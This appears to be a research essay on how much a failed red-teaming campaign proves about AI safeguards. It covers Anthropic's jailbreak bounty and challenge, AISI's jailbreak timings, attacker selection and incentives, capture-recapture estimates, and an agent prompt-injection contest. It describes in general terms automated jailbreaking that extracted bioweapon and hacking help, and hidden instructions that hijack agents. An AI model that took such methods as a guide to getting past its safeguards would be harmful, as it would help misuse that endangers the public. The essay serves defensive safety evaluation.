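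The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The newer generation is probably stronger, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the figure appears to compare only one search per generation. If the time to a break follows an exponential distribution, two equally strong systems would show a gap this large in favour of the newer one about 2% of the time. The true ratio could be anything from just over 1 to more than 1,600.

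"Between generations" also suggests a general trend, but AISI's other results do not support one. It found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took experts many hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, reports that breaking the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Within a single model, other kinds of harmful request are usually much easier to unlock than biological ones. Models whose weights anyone can download fell very quickly. Developers' investment in safeguards seems to explain most of the variation, and AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

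*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 Indian Express report on the institute, gives a more recent figure. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The earlier test took seven hours but covered a different subject, so the similar times are not evidence that progress has stalled.

The same report describes how four experts on the team used their own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed chatbot that had refused to help with a biological weapon, until it eventually complied. An hour of the team's time therefore includes a lot of computing and draws on software built before the timed work began. The team broke one leading system in seven such hours, while the bounty's participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's prototype without finding a universal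 jailbreak. The prototype was a different and unusually strict system, but part of that gap may be due to differences between the attackers.

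## Who the attackers were: expertise and diversity

An attacker's expertise has two parts. Skill at attacking safeguards means knowing how models and classifiers tend to fail, and what to try next when one of them blocks an attempt. Domain knowledge means knowing the harmful subject, such as chemistry or virology. Many people have only one of the two. A professional bug hunter may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's chemistry is correct, and a chemist may give up after a few refusals.

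The kind of expertise that matters more depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer who claims that novices cannot get detailed help needs attackers who are good at getting past safeguards. They don't have to know much chemistry, because the organisers can supply it through the questions and the grading. A developer who claims that a trained chemist cannot get the one step she is missing needs chemists on the red team, since they know what to ask for and can recognise a useful answer that a rubric would mark wrong. If the claim is that nobody will publish a universal jailbreak for others to copy, the relevant attacker is the best jailbreaker who might take an interest, even if she has no wish to hurt anyone.

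In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues require red teamers to be more competent, on average, than the novices who might misuse the model. They define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the risk domain and less than $30,000 to spend. This definition doesn't limit jailbreaking skill, so a security engineer who has never studied biology counts as a novice. A red team could also be much better than the typical novice and still have nobody as good as the best novice in a thousand. If that novice sells or posts her method, the typical novice no longer needs jailbreaking skill. The safety case partly accounts for this, because its hypothetical developer buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford.

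Domain knowledge also affects how realistic the test is. A novice who gets a wrong answer may lose weeks acting on it, while a red teamer who knows the right answer spots the mistake and tries again. Clymer and colleagues think it is most realistic to withhold the answers from red teamers and penalise every wrong submission heavily, though they add that people who return for several rounds may learn the answers anyway. Knowing the answers doesn't weaken a null result, because if people who knew what a correct answer looked like still couldn't get one, a novice would probably do worse.

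### How Anthropic chose the bounty's participants

Anthropic received 800 applications for its 2024 bounty and invited 405 people, including six it recruited by other routes. Sharma and colleagues list the selection criteria as available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Applicants answered open-ended questions, Claude 3 Opus scored their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. The invitees included academic researchers, university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. Most said they had jailbroken language models before, and some were full-time bug-bounty hunters.

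These details help, but they describe everyone invited, and only 183 people became active. If the full-time hunters had better-paid work elsewhere, the active group may have been much less experienced than the invited one. The scores are also weak evidence of skill, since they partly measure how well people write about jailbreaking. It would be more useful to know how many participants had already broken a comparable system. Anthropic accepted about half of applicants, so its selection probably raised the average skill without producing an elite group.

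None of the stated criteria concerns knowledge of chemistry, biology or nuclear physics. That suits Anthropic's argument, which is about novices, but it also makes the null result weak evidence about what a specialist could get.

### A break that the bounty missed

Anthropic's later work shows how much the choice of attackers can matter. The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts with automated tools did.

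The bounty missed a break that adversaries like those experts could have found, which undermines the first premise of the argument from a failed search for such adversaries. The premise may still hold for a hobbyist working alone, and the bounty's result remains reasonable evidence about hobbyists. A developer who writes "our bounty found no universal jailbreak" therefore needs to say what kind of attacker the participants resembled.

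The footnote doesn't show how much of the difference came from skill. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many experts there were or how many hours they worked, and the bounty's participants might have done as well with the same tools. They thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the system, but don't say whether these were the same experts.

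The miss also matters for the production-grade system that came next. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak there either, and the paper reports no attempt by outside experts. All three earlier systems had universal jailbreaks, and bounty participants found them in two of the three systems. If participants therefore have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding a universal jailbreak when one exists, their failure to find one lowers a 50% prior probability that the system has one to 25%, but a 90% prior only to 75%. Since all three predecessors were broken, a prior nearer 90% seems reasonable.

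Three systems are a very small sample, and two in three probably overstates how often the bounty finds breaks that exist. A system is counted only if someone broke it, and the bounty's participants broke two of the three. If they missed a break in another version and no outside expert attacked it, the count would not include that miss.

### Would the right person have taken part?

Suppose one attacker in 100 has the skill to find a particular break. If organisers drew 183 attackers at random, the chance that none of them had the skill would be 0.99^183, or about 16%. With 20 attackers, it would be 0.99^20, or about 82%. The table gives this chance for other levels of rarity.

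| Share of attackers who could find the break | Nobody among 20 can | Nobody among 183 can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 83% |

A crowd of 183 is therefore likely to find breaks that many people could find, but it can easily miss those that need a rare talent. If all 183 fail, that shows only, at the usual 95% level, that fewer than about one attacker in 60 could find the break. A much lower rate could still matter, because if 50,000 people try to jailbreak a popular chatbot and one in 1,000 can do it, 50 people have a working method.

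These figures also assume that everyone with the skill puts in enough hours to use it. If half of them leave early, the share who would succeed drops from one in 100 to one in 200, and the chance that nobody in a crowd of 183 would succeed rises from 16% to 40%.

In practice, organisers don't draw attackers at random, and the way they select them can raise or lower the chance of finding a break. If an organiser invites 20 people because they have broken similar systems, each might have a one-in-five chance of being able to find the break. The chance that none of them can is then about 1%, far lower than for the random crowd of 183. But the strongest attackers may never apply, perhaps because they work for a rival developer or expect to earn more elsewhere. If only one applicant in 500 has the skill, the chance that a group of 183 lacks it rises to 69%. Readers can't tell from the headcount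 which situation applies, so the report has to include the selection method.

### Diversity and headcount

The calculation counts each attacker as an independent chance of finding a break, but people who learned from the same forum and use the same methods are closer to a single attacker. Suppose 183 people use only five different approaches, and each approach has a one-in-100 chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 95%, compared with 16% for 183 different approaches. A red team's diversity depends on how much its members' approaches differ, and differences in nationality or job title are at best a rough guide to that.

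Evidence from ordinary software suggests that bringing in new people helps a lot. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers who took part, with an exponent of 1.10, so programmes with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each researcher's finds in a single programme tailed off quickly. On the fitted curve, a tenth find by the same person was about 70 times rarer than a first. Across all the programmes, a person's tenth find was only about 11 times rarer than their first, so moving to a new target seems to have helped.

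Maillart and colleagues explain this with an earlier theory that each researcher soon finds all they can in one product with their particular mix of skills and habits of thought. They advise organisers to spend more on recruiting newcomers to a programme than on keeping researchers who have already done well.

That advice needs some care when the target is a single, very hard break. Programmes with more bugs may attract more researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if newcomers added little. Newly launched programmes also gave researchers a reason to leave, because they offered easier finds. The one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours, and newcomers who each stayed for an afternoon would not have found it, so a campaign needs new people who will stay.

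Developers who train on red-team data have a further reason to recruit new people, because a classifier trained on someone's attacks will probably recognise that person's next one. When Cunningham and colleagues measured how well their probes resist jailbreaks, they sensibly used only attacks by red teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train a classifier. In a live campaign, if last year's attackers return and find fewer breaks in the new version, the classifier may have learned their habits without becoming much harder for a stranger to break.

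*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 31,000 security reports for Firefox and Chromium, the code behind Google Chrome. Only about 4% to 12% of vulnerabilities had a second, independent finder, depending on the browser and the type of release, partly because developers repaired many of them before anyone else had much time to look. But the types of vulnerability also differed significantly between the companies' own security teams, outside bug hunters and the real attackers who exploited the browsers.

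So outside testers might find flaws even when an internal red team finds none, and real attackers who look in different places might find flaws that outside testers missed. The same may be true of chatbots, although nobody has published a comparable record for jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues recommend combining contractors with a public bounty. The developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, so they bring more skill than a novice would. The bounty adds variety, so the campaign covers more of the possible strategies. Clymer and colleagues also suggest dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep everyone motivated. But if the organiser ranks attackers by early results, this could make the group less diverse, because someone trying an unusual approach may have no success for weeks while colleagues have partial successes with familiar ones.

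### What overlap between finders can show

When separate searchers keep finding the same things, there is probably little left to find. Ecologists turn this intuition into an estimate called capture-recapture. They catch *n*₁ animals, tag and release them, and later catch *n*₂ animals, of which *m* carry tags. The tagged share of the second catch, *m*/*n*₂, should roughly match the tagged share of the whole population, *n*₁/*N*. Solving for the population size gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes as the simplest of its kind:

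*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Red teams could use it to estimate the number of partial jailbreaks. Suppose one team finds 10 and another, working separately, finds 8. If 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20, of which the teams have found 14. If only one is the same, the estimated total is 80, of which they have found 17.

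If two teams both find nothing, the estimate is 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The teams would get this same result if the system had a break that was too hard for both of them, so any rule that fills in a number here is dangerous. *Crowdtesting* (2018), on when to stop a crowd's search for software bugs, adds the two samples together whenever they don't overlap. That may do little harm when bugs are plentiful, but two empty samples add up to zero. An organiser who used the rule for red teaming would declare the system sound whenever both teams found nothing.

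Even when teams find many breaks, the estimate tends to be too low if some breaks are much harder to find than others. Suppose a system has ten easy breaks, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, two teams find ten breaks each, and about 8.2 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of 12.2. Together the teams have found 11.8, so the search looks almost complete, but about eight breaks remain, nearly all of them hard.

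Inspections of real software show the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. More elaborate models, such as the one in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), allow for bugs of unequal difficulty and finders of unequal ability, but they still need some bugs to have been found.

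When a campaign finds no universal jailbreak, it is a clear warning that much remains to be found if few attackers reported the same partial jailbreaks, but only mildly reassuring if many did. A universal jailbreak is likely to be hard to find, and attackers who share tips will report the same jailbreaks however much they have missed. To use this overlap as evidence, organisers need to keep duplicate reports and record which attackers were in contact with each other.

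### Testing the attackers on a system they can break

Organisers can check a team's ability by giving it a control, a system known to have the kind of break the team is looking for. If the team breaks the control but not the target, the null result is less likely to be due to weak attackers. If it breaks neither, the null result is worth very little as evidence. The comparison is fairest when the team doesn't know which system is which and has the same questions, grader and time for both.

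The control must also be hard enough to break. Almost anyone can break a model with weak safeguards, so doing so doesn't show that an attacker could break a well-defended one. Anthropic's older designs would make good controls for its newer ones, because attackers broke them only after many hours of work. Its bounty programme as a whole has in effect passed this test, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of those who broke the older systems went on to attack the newer ones. If the best of them had left, the earlier successes would be poor evidence of the remaining attackers' skill.

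A single control is only a rough check. Even if a team breaks three out of three, the 95% lower limit on its true success rate for systems of that difficulty is only 37%. Ten out of ten would raise the limit to 74%. Few organisers have the resources to run ten controls in one campaign, but a team that works on many systems builds up a similar record over time. The AI Security Institute's team has an unbroken record of success, so its failure on a new system after a serious attempt would be much stronger evidence than the same failure by a group with no known record.

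A report on the attackers should therefore include:

- how the organisers selected them, how many people applied, and the experience of those who actually took part
- how many had attacked comparable systems before, and how many of those had succeeded
- how past successes were spread across the group, since a team whose earlier breaks all came from one person depends on that person being there
- the broad families of approach that people tried and how many tried each, without details that would help an attacker
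- which control systems the same people attacked, and how long they took to break them

For the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues use a survey to list a wide range of techniques that participants tried, but they don't say how many people tried each one. The highest-scoring reports relied mainly on two strategies, so the range of techniques that worked was much narrower than the range people tried.

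An organiser could report most of this in a few sentences: "Forty people took part. Twelve had previously found a universal jailbreak in a comparable system, and nine of those worked for at least 30 hours. Five of the nine broke last year's version, which we included as a control, but none of the forty broke the new one."

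## What the attackers stood to gain: bounties, prizes and contracts

Skilled attackers are no use to a red-team campaign if they don't try. A developer could invite 1,000 of the best jailbreakers, offer a T-shirt as the prize, and truthfully announce two months later that none of them had broken the system, even if only about fifty logged in and most of those left within an hour. A developer who pays only for breaks spends almost nothing on such a result, and offering a smaller prize makes it both cheaper and more likely.

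### When an attacker gives up

Consider someone who attacks chatbots purely for money. She could earn *w* dollars an hour elsewhere, and the organiser offers *B* dollars for a break. If her chance of finding one in the next hour is *p*, that hour earns her *pB* on average. It is worth working while *pB* exceeds *w*, so she stops when

*p* < *w*/*B*

If an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour and the prize is $15,000, she stops when she expects a break to take more than 150 hours on average. The table gives this limit for other prizes and other values of her time.

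| Prize | Time worth $25 an hour | Time worth $100 an hour | Time worth $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| $15,000 | 600 | 150 | 60 |
| $100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| $1,000,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

If every attacker valued her time at $100 an hour and knew her odds of success, a null result from a $15,000 bounty would be good evidence against a break that takes 50 hours. It would be no evidence about a break that takes 1,000 hours, because nobody would have spent $100,000 worth of time looking for it.

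Real attackers have to guess their odds of success, and they lower their guess as they fail. Suppose an attacker values her time at $100 an hour and initially expects one break per 50 hours, with about as much confidence as if she had seen one break in 50 hours of work. After *t* hours without success, her estimate drops to one break per (50 + *t*) hours. With a $15,000 prize, she gives up after 100 hours, when her estimate reaches one break per 150 hours. A $30,000 prize would keep her going for 250 hours, and for $3,000 she would never start.

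Together, a crowd of such people can search for much longer than a well-informed attacker would. If 183 of them each work for 100 hours, they put in 18,300 hours and would almost certainly find a break that takes 3,700 hours on average. But each has less than a 3% chance of finding it, so the prize has an expected value of about $400 to her, in return for up to $10,000 of her time. A bounty can therefore turn up rare breaks if enough people overrate their chances, but the experienced attackers organisers most want are less likely to make that mistake.

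Bounties for ordinary software seem to follow the same pattern. Lemos (2015), in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*, describes research suggesting that paying people to report flaws privately works best for removing easy-to-find flaws. In the HackerOne programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, rewards rose as a researcher found more bugs in a programme, but too slowly to offset the drop in finds. On their fitted curves, the expected payoff at a researcher's tenth find in one programme was about a third of that at the first. For a researcher who moved between programmes, the expected payoff at the tenth find was about one and a half times that at the first, which gave researchers a financial incentive to move on.

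Researchers moved on to new programmes. In the simplest of the paper's regressions, each new programme that launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. In the stopping model, a new target with easily found flaws raises *w*, the value of an hour spent elsewhere. A bounty can therefore lose its best attackers even if the organiser changes nothing.

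### What Anthropic paid

In the 2024 bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak report and paid more for reports that answered more of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues put total payments at $95,000, of which almost $3,000 went to people who answered the survey about their hours. The remaining $92,000 or so, divided by the central estimate of 4,720 hours, comes to about $20 an hour. Earnings varied widely, because anyone without a qualifying report earned nothing.

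Paying for partial success attracts people who doubt they can answer every question, but it also weakens the reward for finishing. If Anthropic paid in proportion to the number of questions answered, each one was worth $1,500. Someone who had answered nine and valued their time at $100 an hour would give up once the last looked likely to take more than 15 hours. A universal jailbreak has to answer the hardest question, so the organiser most needs people to persist at this point. A large bonus for answering all ten would fix this without reducing the partial payments.

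Attackers earned nothing extra for any detail beyond the half required for payment, which is why Sharma and colleagues think more incentive might have produced stronger attacks.

Anthropic opened the public challenge on 3 February 2025 without any prize. Sharma and colleagues report that two days later Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes. Anthropic then chose to pay the other two entrants who had passed every level, which brought the total to $55,000, or about $15 for each of the roughly 3,700 hours participants worked.

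A prize for the first finder is worth less than its face value, because someone else may win it. To an entrant who expected to lose the race half the time, the $20,000 prize would have been worth $10,000. If they valued their time at $100 an hour, they would have stopped once they expected a success to take more than 100 hours. The extra payments came as a surprise, so they cannot have motivated anyone during the challenge, though they may encourage people to enter the next one.

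All four successes came after Anthropic announced the prizes, but by then participants had also had longer to learn. Anthropic could partly separate the two explanations by publishing the hours worked each day. A jump on 5 February, particularly from new accounts, would suggest that the prizes mattered.

### Curiosity, reputation and competition

People attack chatbots for reasons other than money, since some began the challenge when it offered none. The average earnings also suggest this. Most security specialists could make far more than $15 or $20 an hour, so participants who knew the odds and valued their time at $100 an hour would not have joined for the money. But some may have been students happy to work for $20 an hour, and others may have overestimated their chances. We can't tell from either campaign how much each of these reasons contributed.

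Curiosity lowers *w* in the stopping model, because an hour of work is less of a burden to someone who enjoys it. It is a good reason to start on a new safeguard, but probably a weaker reason to continue once the puzzle becomes repetitive work. By the fortieth hour, an attacker may be rewording a prompt that the classifier has blocked thirty times.

Reputation works more like an addition to *B*. Maillart and colleagues point out that finding a bug nobody else has found can make a researcher's career, though looking for one is a risky strategy. If someone expects $10,000 worth of future work from being known as the person who broke Claude, a $15,000 prize is worth $25,000 to her, and her limit moves from one success per 150 hours to one per 250. This extra reward is largest for the rarest breaks, where a cash bounty is weakest. Organisers can also weaken the reputational incentive. Maillart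 and colleagues warn that by using its bounty to pick people to hire, Uber risked losing researchers who did not expect a job offer.

Competition motivates some people more than money does, but each additional rival lowers everyone's chance of being first. It also discourages entrants from sharing their methods, so their searches overlap less, but they can't build on each other's work.

Because of these motives, *w*/*B* poorly predicts when any particular person will stop, but it is still useful as a warning. If an organiser wants readers to believe that people searched for breaks that take thousands of hours to find, and the prize would cover only 150 hours, the organiser should explain why anyone kept looking.

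### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Companies used unclaimed prizes as advertising long before chatbots existed. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) criticized the practice on three grounds.

He thought most contests were unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness as a result, even one with no practical use. But a typical contest hid the algorithm and accepted only one kind of success. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, although cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed.

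He also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, he said, that may not amount to 1,000 hours of analysis, because they may all have tried the same things. He added that they may not have been competent. It is also unclear how much work was duplicated in Anthropic's bounty.

Schneier's third argument is about money. He valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour. At that rate a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work, which was not enough "to even dig through the code". A $100,000 prize might be worth a look, and $1 million would start to be interesting. Even then, the analyst might find nothing, might be beaten to the prize, or might not get paid. Someone that good could instead take paid work or analyse a system that would lead to a publishable paper. At Schneier's rate, the bounty's top payment would have covered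 three weeks.

The stopping model also has to account for whether attackers trust the sponsor. Schneier observed that people did not believe little-known companies would judge the results fairly. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its own challenge and also decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. It ruled against itself and paid more than it had promised, which should make its next offer more credible.

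A reader who replied to Schneier on a mailing list that month, in *Re* (1998), added a fourth objection, that someone who can break the system may not report it because they might gain much more by waiting to use the break until the product ships. Schneier's essay makes a similar point. He imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who can break into his house and steal a book, and suggests that a burglar might get in, look around, and decide to come back when there is something more valuable to take.

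An attacker is more tempted to delay reporting a jailbreak if the system will be released. Anthropic's prototype was too strict to release, so a jailbreak that worked only on the prototype had little resale value. One that might also work on its successors was worth more, and someone who found it could reasonably have kept it secret.

Schneier concludes that his burglary contest "proved nothing". That is right if proof means certainty, but his objections are reasons to think that a contest has low detection power. If 500 professional burglars had each spent a week on the house and failed to get in, its owner would have a little more reason to think it was secure.

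Schneier allows some exceptions. RSA, a security company, offered prizes for factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects its encryption. He considered these contests fair and successful because researchers already wanted to work on factoring, and the prizes only drew attention to it. His own team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a cipher it had designed, whatever that turned out to be.

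Bruce Schneier co-designed Twofish and had an obvious interest in praising its contest, but the contest was well designed. It offered a prize for the best attack even if nobody broke the cipher, so analysts did not have to believe that a break existed before starting work. A red-team organiser could copy it by guaranteeing a large sum for the best attack found by the deadline, even if that attack fell short of a break. The organiser would then have to pay even for a null result.

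### Can an unclaimed reward measure security?

Stuart Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, took a much more favourable view of prizes. He wanted buyers to be able to compare the security of two products, and proposed a measure he called the cost to break. This is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. Rewards can put limits on it from both sides:

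- A company offers a fixed reward for every vulnerability in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would do so and keep the difference, so the cost to break must be at least as high as the reward.
- The company also offers a reward for a vulnerability in a competitor's product. If someone claims it, a criminal could have bought the same vulnerability at that price, so the competitor's cost to break is no higher.

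If nobody had claimed a $250 reward for breaking a company's product, but someone had claimed a $100 reward for breaking its competitor's, the company could advertise that its product was harder to break.

Schneier's and Schechter's economic arguments conflict less than they seem to, because both assume that attackers weigh the prize against the work. Schneier concludes that small prizes attract little work, and Schechter concludes that an unclaimed prize shows that a break is expensive relative to that prize. An unclaimed $15,000 prize would then be evidence that a break costs about $15,000 or more, which is useful to know but falls far short of showing that the system is secure.

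Even that limit needs adjusting. Andy Ozment (2004) points out in *Bug Auctions* that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because testers also face risk and transaction costs. If testers think there is a 50% chance that a break exists and a 50% chance that someone else will find it first, a $20,000 reward is worth about $5,000 to each of them, and they will ignore a break that would cost $6,000 to find. The lower limit on the cost to break is then closer to $5,000 than to $20,000.

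In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a novice has less than $30,000 to spend. To show that no novice could afford to find a jailbreak, a developer would need to offer a reward of at least $30,000 and have nobody claim it. If testers discount the reward as heavily as in the last example, it would have to be at least $120,000. Anthropic's top payment was $15,000, well below both amounts.

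Schechter compares the cost of a break with what the attacker can gain from it, and notes that the comparison fails if the attacker can spread the cost over many thefts. The cost of a universal jailbreak can be spread this way, because anyone who has a copy can use it.

His upper limit has a different weakness. Someone claimed $20,000 for a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's challenge, so by his argument a criminal could have bought it for the same amount. But many people who would sell a jailbreak to Anthropic would refuse to sell it to someone planning a chemical attack, so a criminal might have had to pay much more.

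Schechter suggests starting with a small reward and raising it until someone claims it. Testers cannot safely wait for a larger reward, because another tester may report the same flaw first. For a safeguard, this would produce an estimate of how hard it is to break instead of a null result. If a $15,000 bounty drew no universal jailbreak in two months, and the organiser then doubled the prize every month until someone claimed it at $60,000, the winning prize would be much better evidence of the difficulty than the two months without a claim. The estimate would be rough, because attackers also get better while the prize is rising.

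Ozment treats the scheme as an auction and looks for ways to cheat in it. Testers could agree to hold back reports until the reward reached some minimum, so he advises organisers to keep the number of participants secret. A tester could report a flaw and then sell it on the black market before it was repaired, so Ozment would withhold part of the reward if an attack using the flaw appeared in that time. A company could plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it, which would reset a reward that had grown too large. He also wants a trusted third party to judge the reports and hold the prize money, so that people are willing to take part.

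He also worries that too few people will enter, because a tester has to learn the product before finding anything and earns nothing for that work if nothing turns up. He recommends offering a high opening reward and committing to keep the programme running for a minimum time or until it has paid out a minimum amount. Anthropic's two-month bounty gave people time to make that work worthwhile. The challenge gave them a week, and the prizes covered only the last part of it.

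### A public contest on AI agents

Contests produce very different headline results when the organisers set a lower bar for success. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers to analyse a public contest that Gray Swan hosted. The targets were AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as reading email, writing code or using a computer. Entrants tried to hijack the agents by hiding malicious instructions in material they would read, such as a web page.

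CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, an average of about 19,000 per model, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Participants in Anthropic's challenge sent more than 300,000 messages to a single system, about 16 times that average, and found one clear universal jailbreak. Attempts and messages are not quite the same unit, but the contests probably differ most in what counted as success. One hijacked agent counted against a model in the agent contest, while Anthropic's participants needed a single strategy that worked on eight questions.

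CAISI reports that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not always more secure. How far the counts reflect the models' security depends on the rules. If an organiser pays the same for a break of any model and lets entrants choose their targets, the stopping model predicts that they will mostly attack the weaker models. The strongest model would then have a low count partly because few people spent much time on it. CAISI's summary omits the number of attempts on each model and the reward for each success, both of which a reader needs to interpret the counts.

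Another finding is a reason to pay more for breaks of the strongest models. In tests after the contest, attacks that had worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse did not hold. Organisers therefore learn more about the other models from a break of the hardest target, which also takes attackers the most time. Equal prizes would steer attackers towards the weakest models, where breaks are least informative.

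### Contractors and conflicts of interest

Contractors on an hourly wage have no reason to stop at *w*/*B*, because they earn the same whether or not they succeed. They are therefore better suited than bounty hunters to long searches for rare breaks, but they cost more per hour. At $100 an hour, the $95,000 that Anthropic spent on its bounty would have paid for 950 hours, about a fifth of the hours the participants worked.

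A wage pays red teamers for their time, however hard they try. Clymer and colleagues warn that red teamers may become bored and stop looking for new attacks. A contractor can spend a week on variations of last week's prompts and bill for every hour. The total hours would look the same as for a week of real effort, so a record of when each person last tried something new would be more informative.

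Some red teamers may even prefer to fail. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who work for the developer, or own part of it, might not want to hinder a release. Suppose an employee holds $200,000 of the company's shares and expects a delayed launch to reduce their value by 2%. Reporting a serious jailbreak would cost her $4,000, so a $2,000 bonus for the report would still leave her worse off. She could act on this incentive without hiding any findings, just by going home at five instead of eight.

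Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the amount of risk their attacks reveal, and barring them from holding shares or otherwise gaining from the release. They would pay members of the public only for success. Combining a wage with a bonus for contractors is sensible because the wage supports long searches and the bonus rewards finding serious risks. But an outside firm that hopes for another contract may still worry that an embarrassing result will lose it the client, even if none of its staff own shares. A developer could reduce that worry by agreeing to several campaigns in advance, or by letting a third party choose the firm.

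A report should therefore describe how the developer paid its red team and what else the members stood to gain or lose. "Independent experts found no universal jailbreak" is stronger evidence if the experts would have earned a large bonus for finding one.

### Terms that keep people away

A campaign's conditions can offset its prize. Some software companies require bounty participants to keep their findings secret, and people who report flaws outside a bounty sometimes face legal threats. In the example above, reputation added $10,000 to a $15,000 prize. A permanent ban on publishing would remove that $10,000 and bring the attacker's limit from 250 hours back to 150. It would also deter academics, who need publications more than prizes.

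Testing safeguards against weapons misuse raises a further problem, because participants must repeatedly ask a chatbot for dangerous information. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer bans accounts for suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. A careful researcher would want written permission before sending the same requests as a test, and might decide that $15,000 was not worth the risk if the terms were vague. Professionals with the most to lose may be the ones who stay away for this reason.

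Developers have good reasons for some of these terms, since a published universal jailbreak would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Anthropic asked entrants in its public challenge to follow a responsible disclosure policy and named the winners after the challenge ended. Ozment recommends a similar practice for software, in which the company credits the finder, under a pseudonym if they prefer, when it releases the fix. This preserves much of the reputational reward without publishing a working attack.

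## What the attackers were given: access, tools and feedback

A skilled, well-paid attacker can still fail because the organisers allow her only fifty messages a day and never tell her whether an answer is detailed enough. A real adversary might have an easier time than that, or a much harder one. To compare the two, readers need to know about the red team's:

- access, meaning what the attackers could see of the system and do to it
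- tools, meaning the software, other models and computing power they worked with
- feedback, meaning what they learned about the result of each attempt
- time limits, meaning how long they had to use all of this

### Levels of access

Software testers distinguish three levels of access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies to AI. With black-box access, people can send inputs to a system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets people inspect the whole system and retrain it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

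Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also keep information and time apart from access to the model itself. Their scheme covers classifiers too:

| Level | Access to the model | Access to its classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, perhaps from a version without safety training | Switch them on or off |
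| Grey-box | See output probabilities and some internal activity; retrain on chosen data | See how they respond to each prompt and answer |
| White-box | See and change all internal activity; retrain by any method | Inspect and test them directly |

"Black-box" describes both a member of the public typing into a guarded chatbot and an evaluator who has an unguarded copy and can switch the classifiers off. A report that gives only the access level therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs.

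Seeing a classifier's scores can help an attacker a great deal, because a score shows whether a change to a message has brought the attacker closer to getting it through. A classifier that only blocks or allows messages doesn't show this partial progress. Similarly, a thief may need 10,000 tries to open a lock with a four-digit code if it only opens or stays shut, but at most 40 if it clicks whenever one digit is right.

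According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government red teams could see classifier scores directly, read documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and test versions of the model with anything from no protection to full protection. Anthropic found that this access let the teams concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly". They discovered several universal jailbreaks, but it is unclear how much of their success came from access, because they were also experts who worked with Anthropic over a long period.

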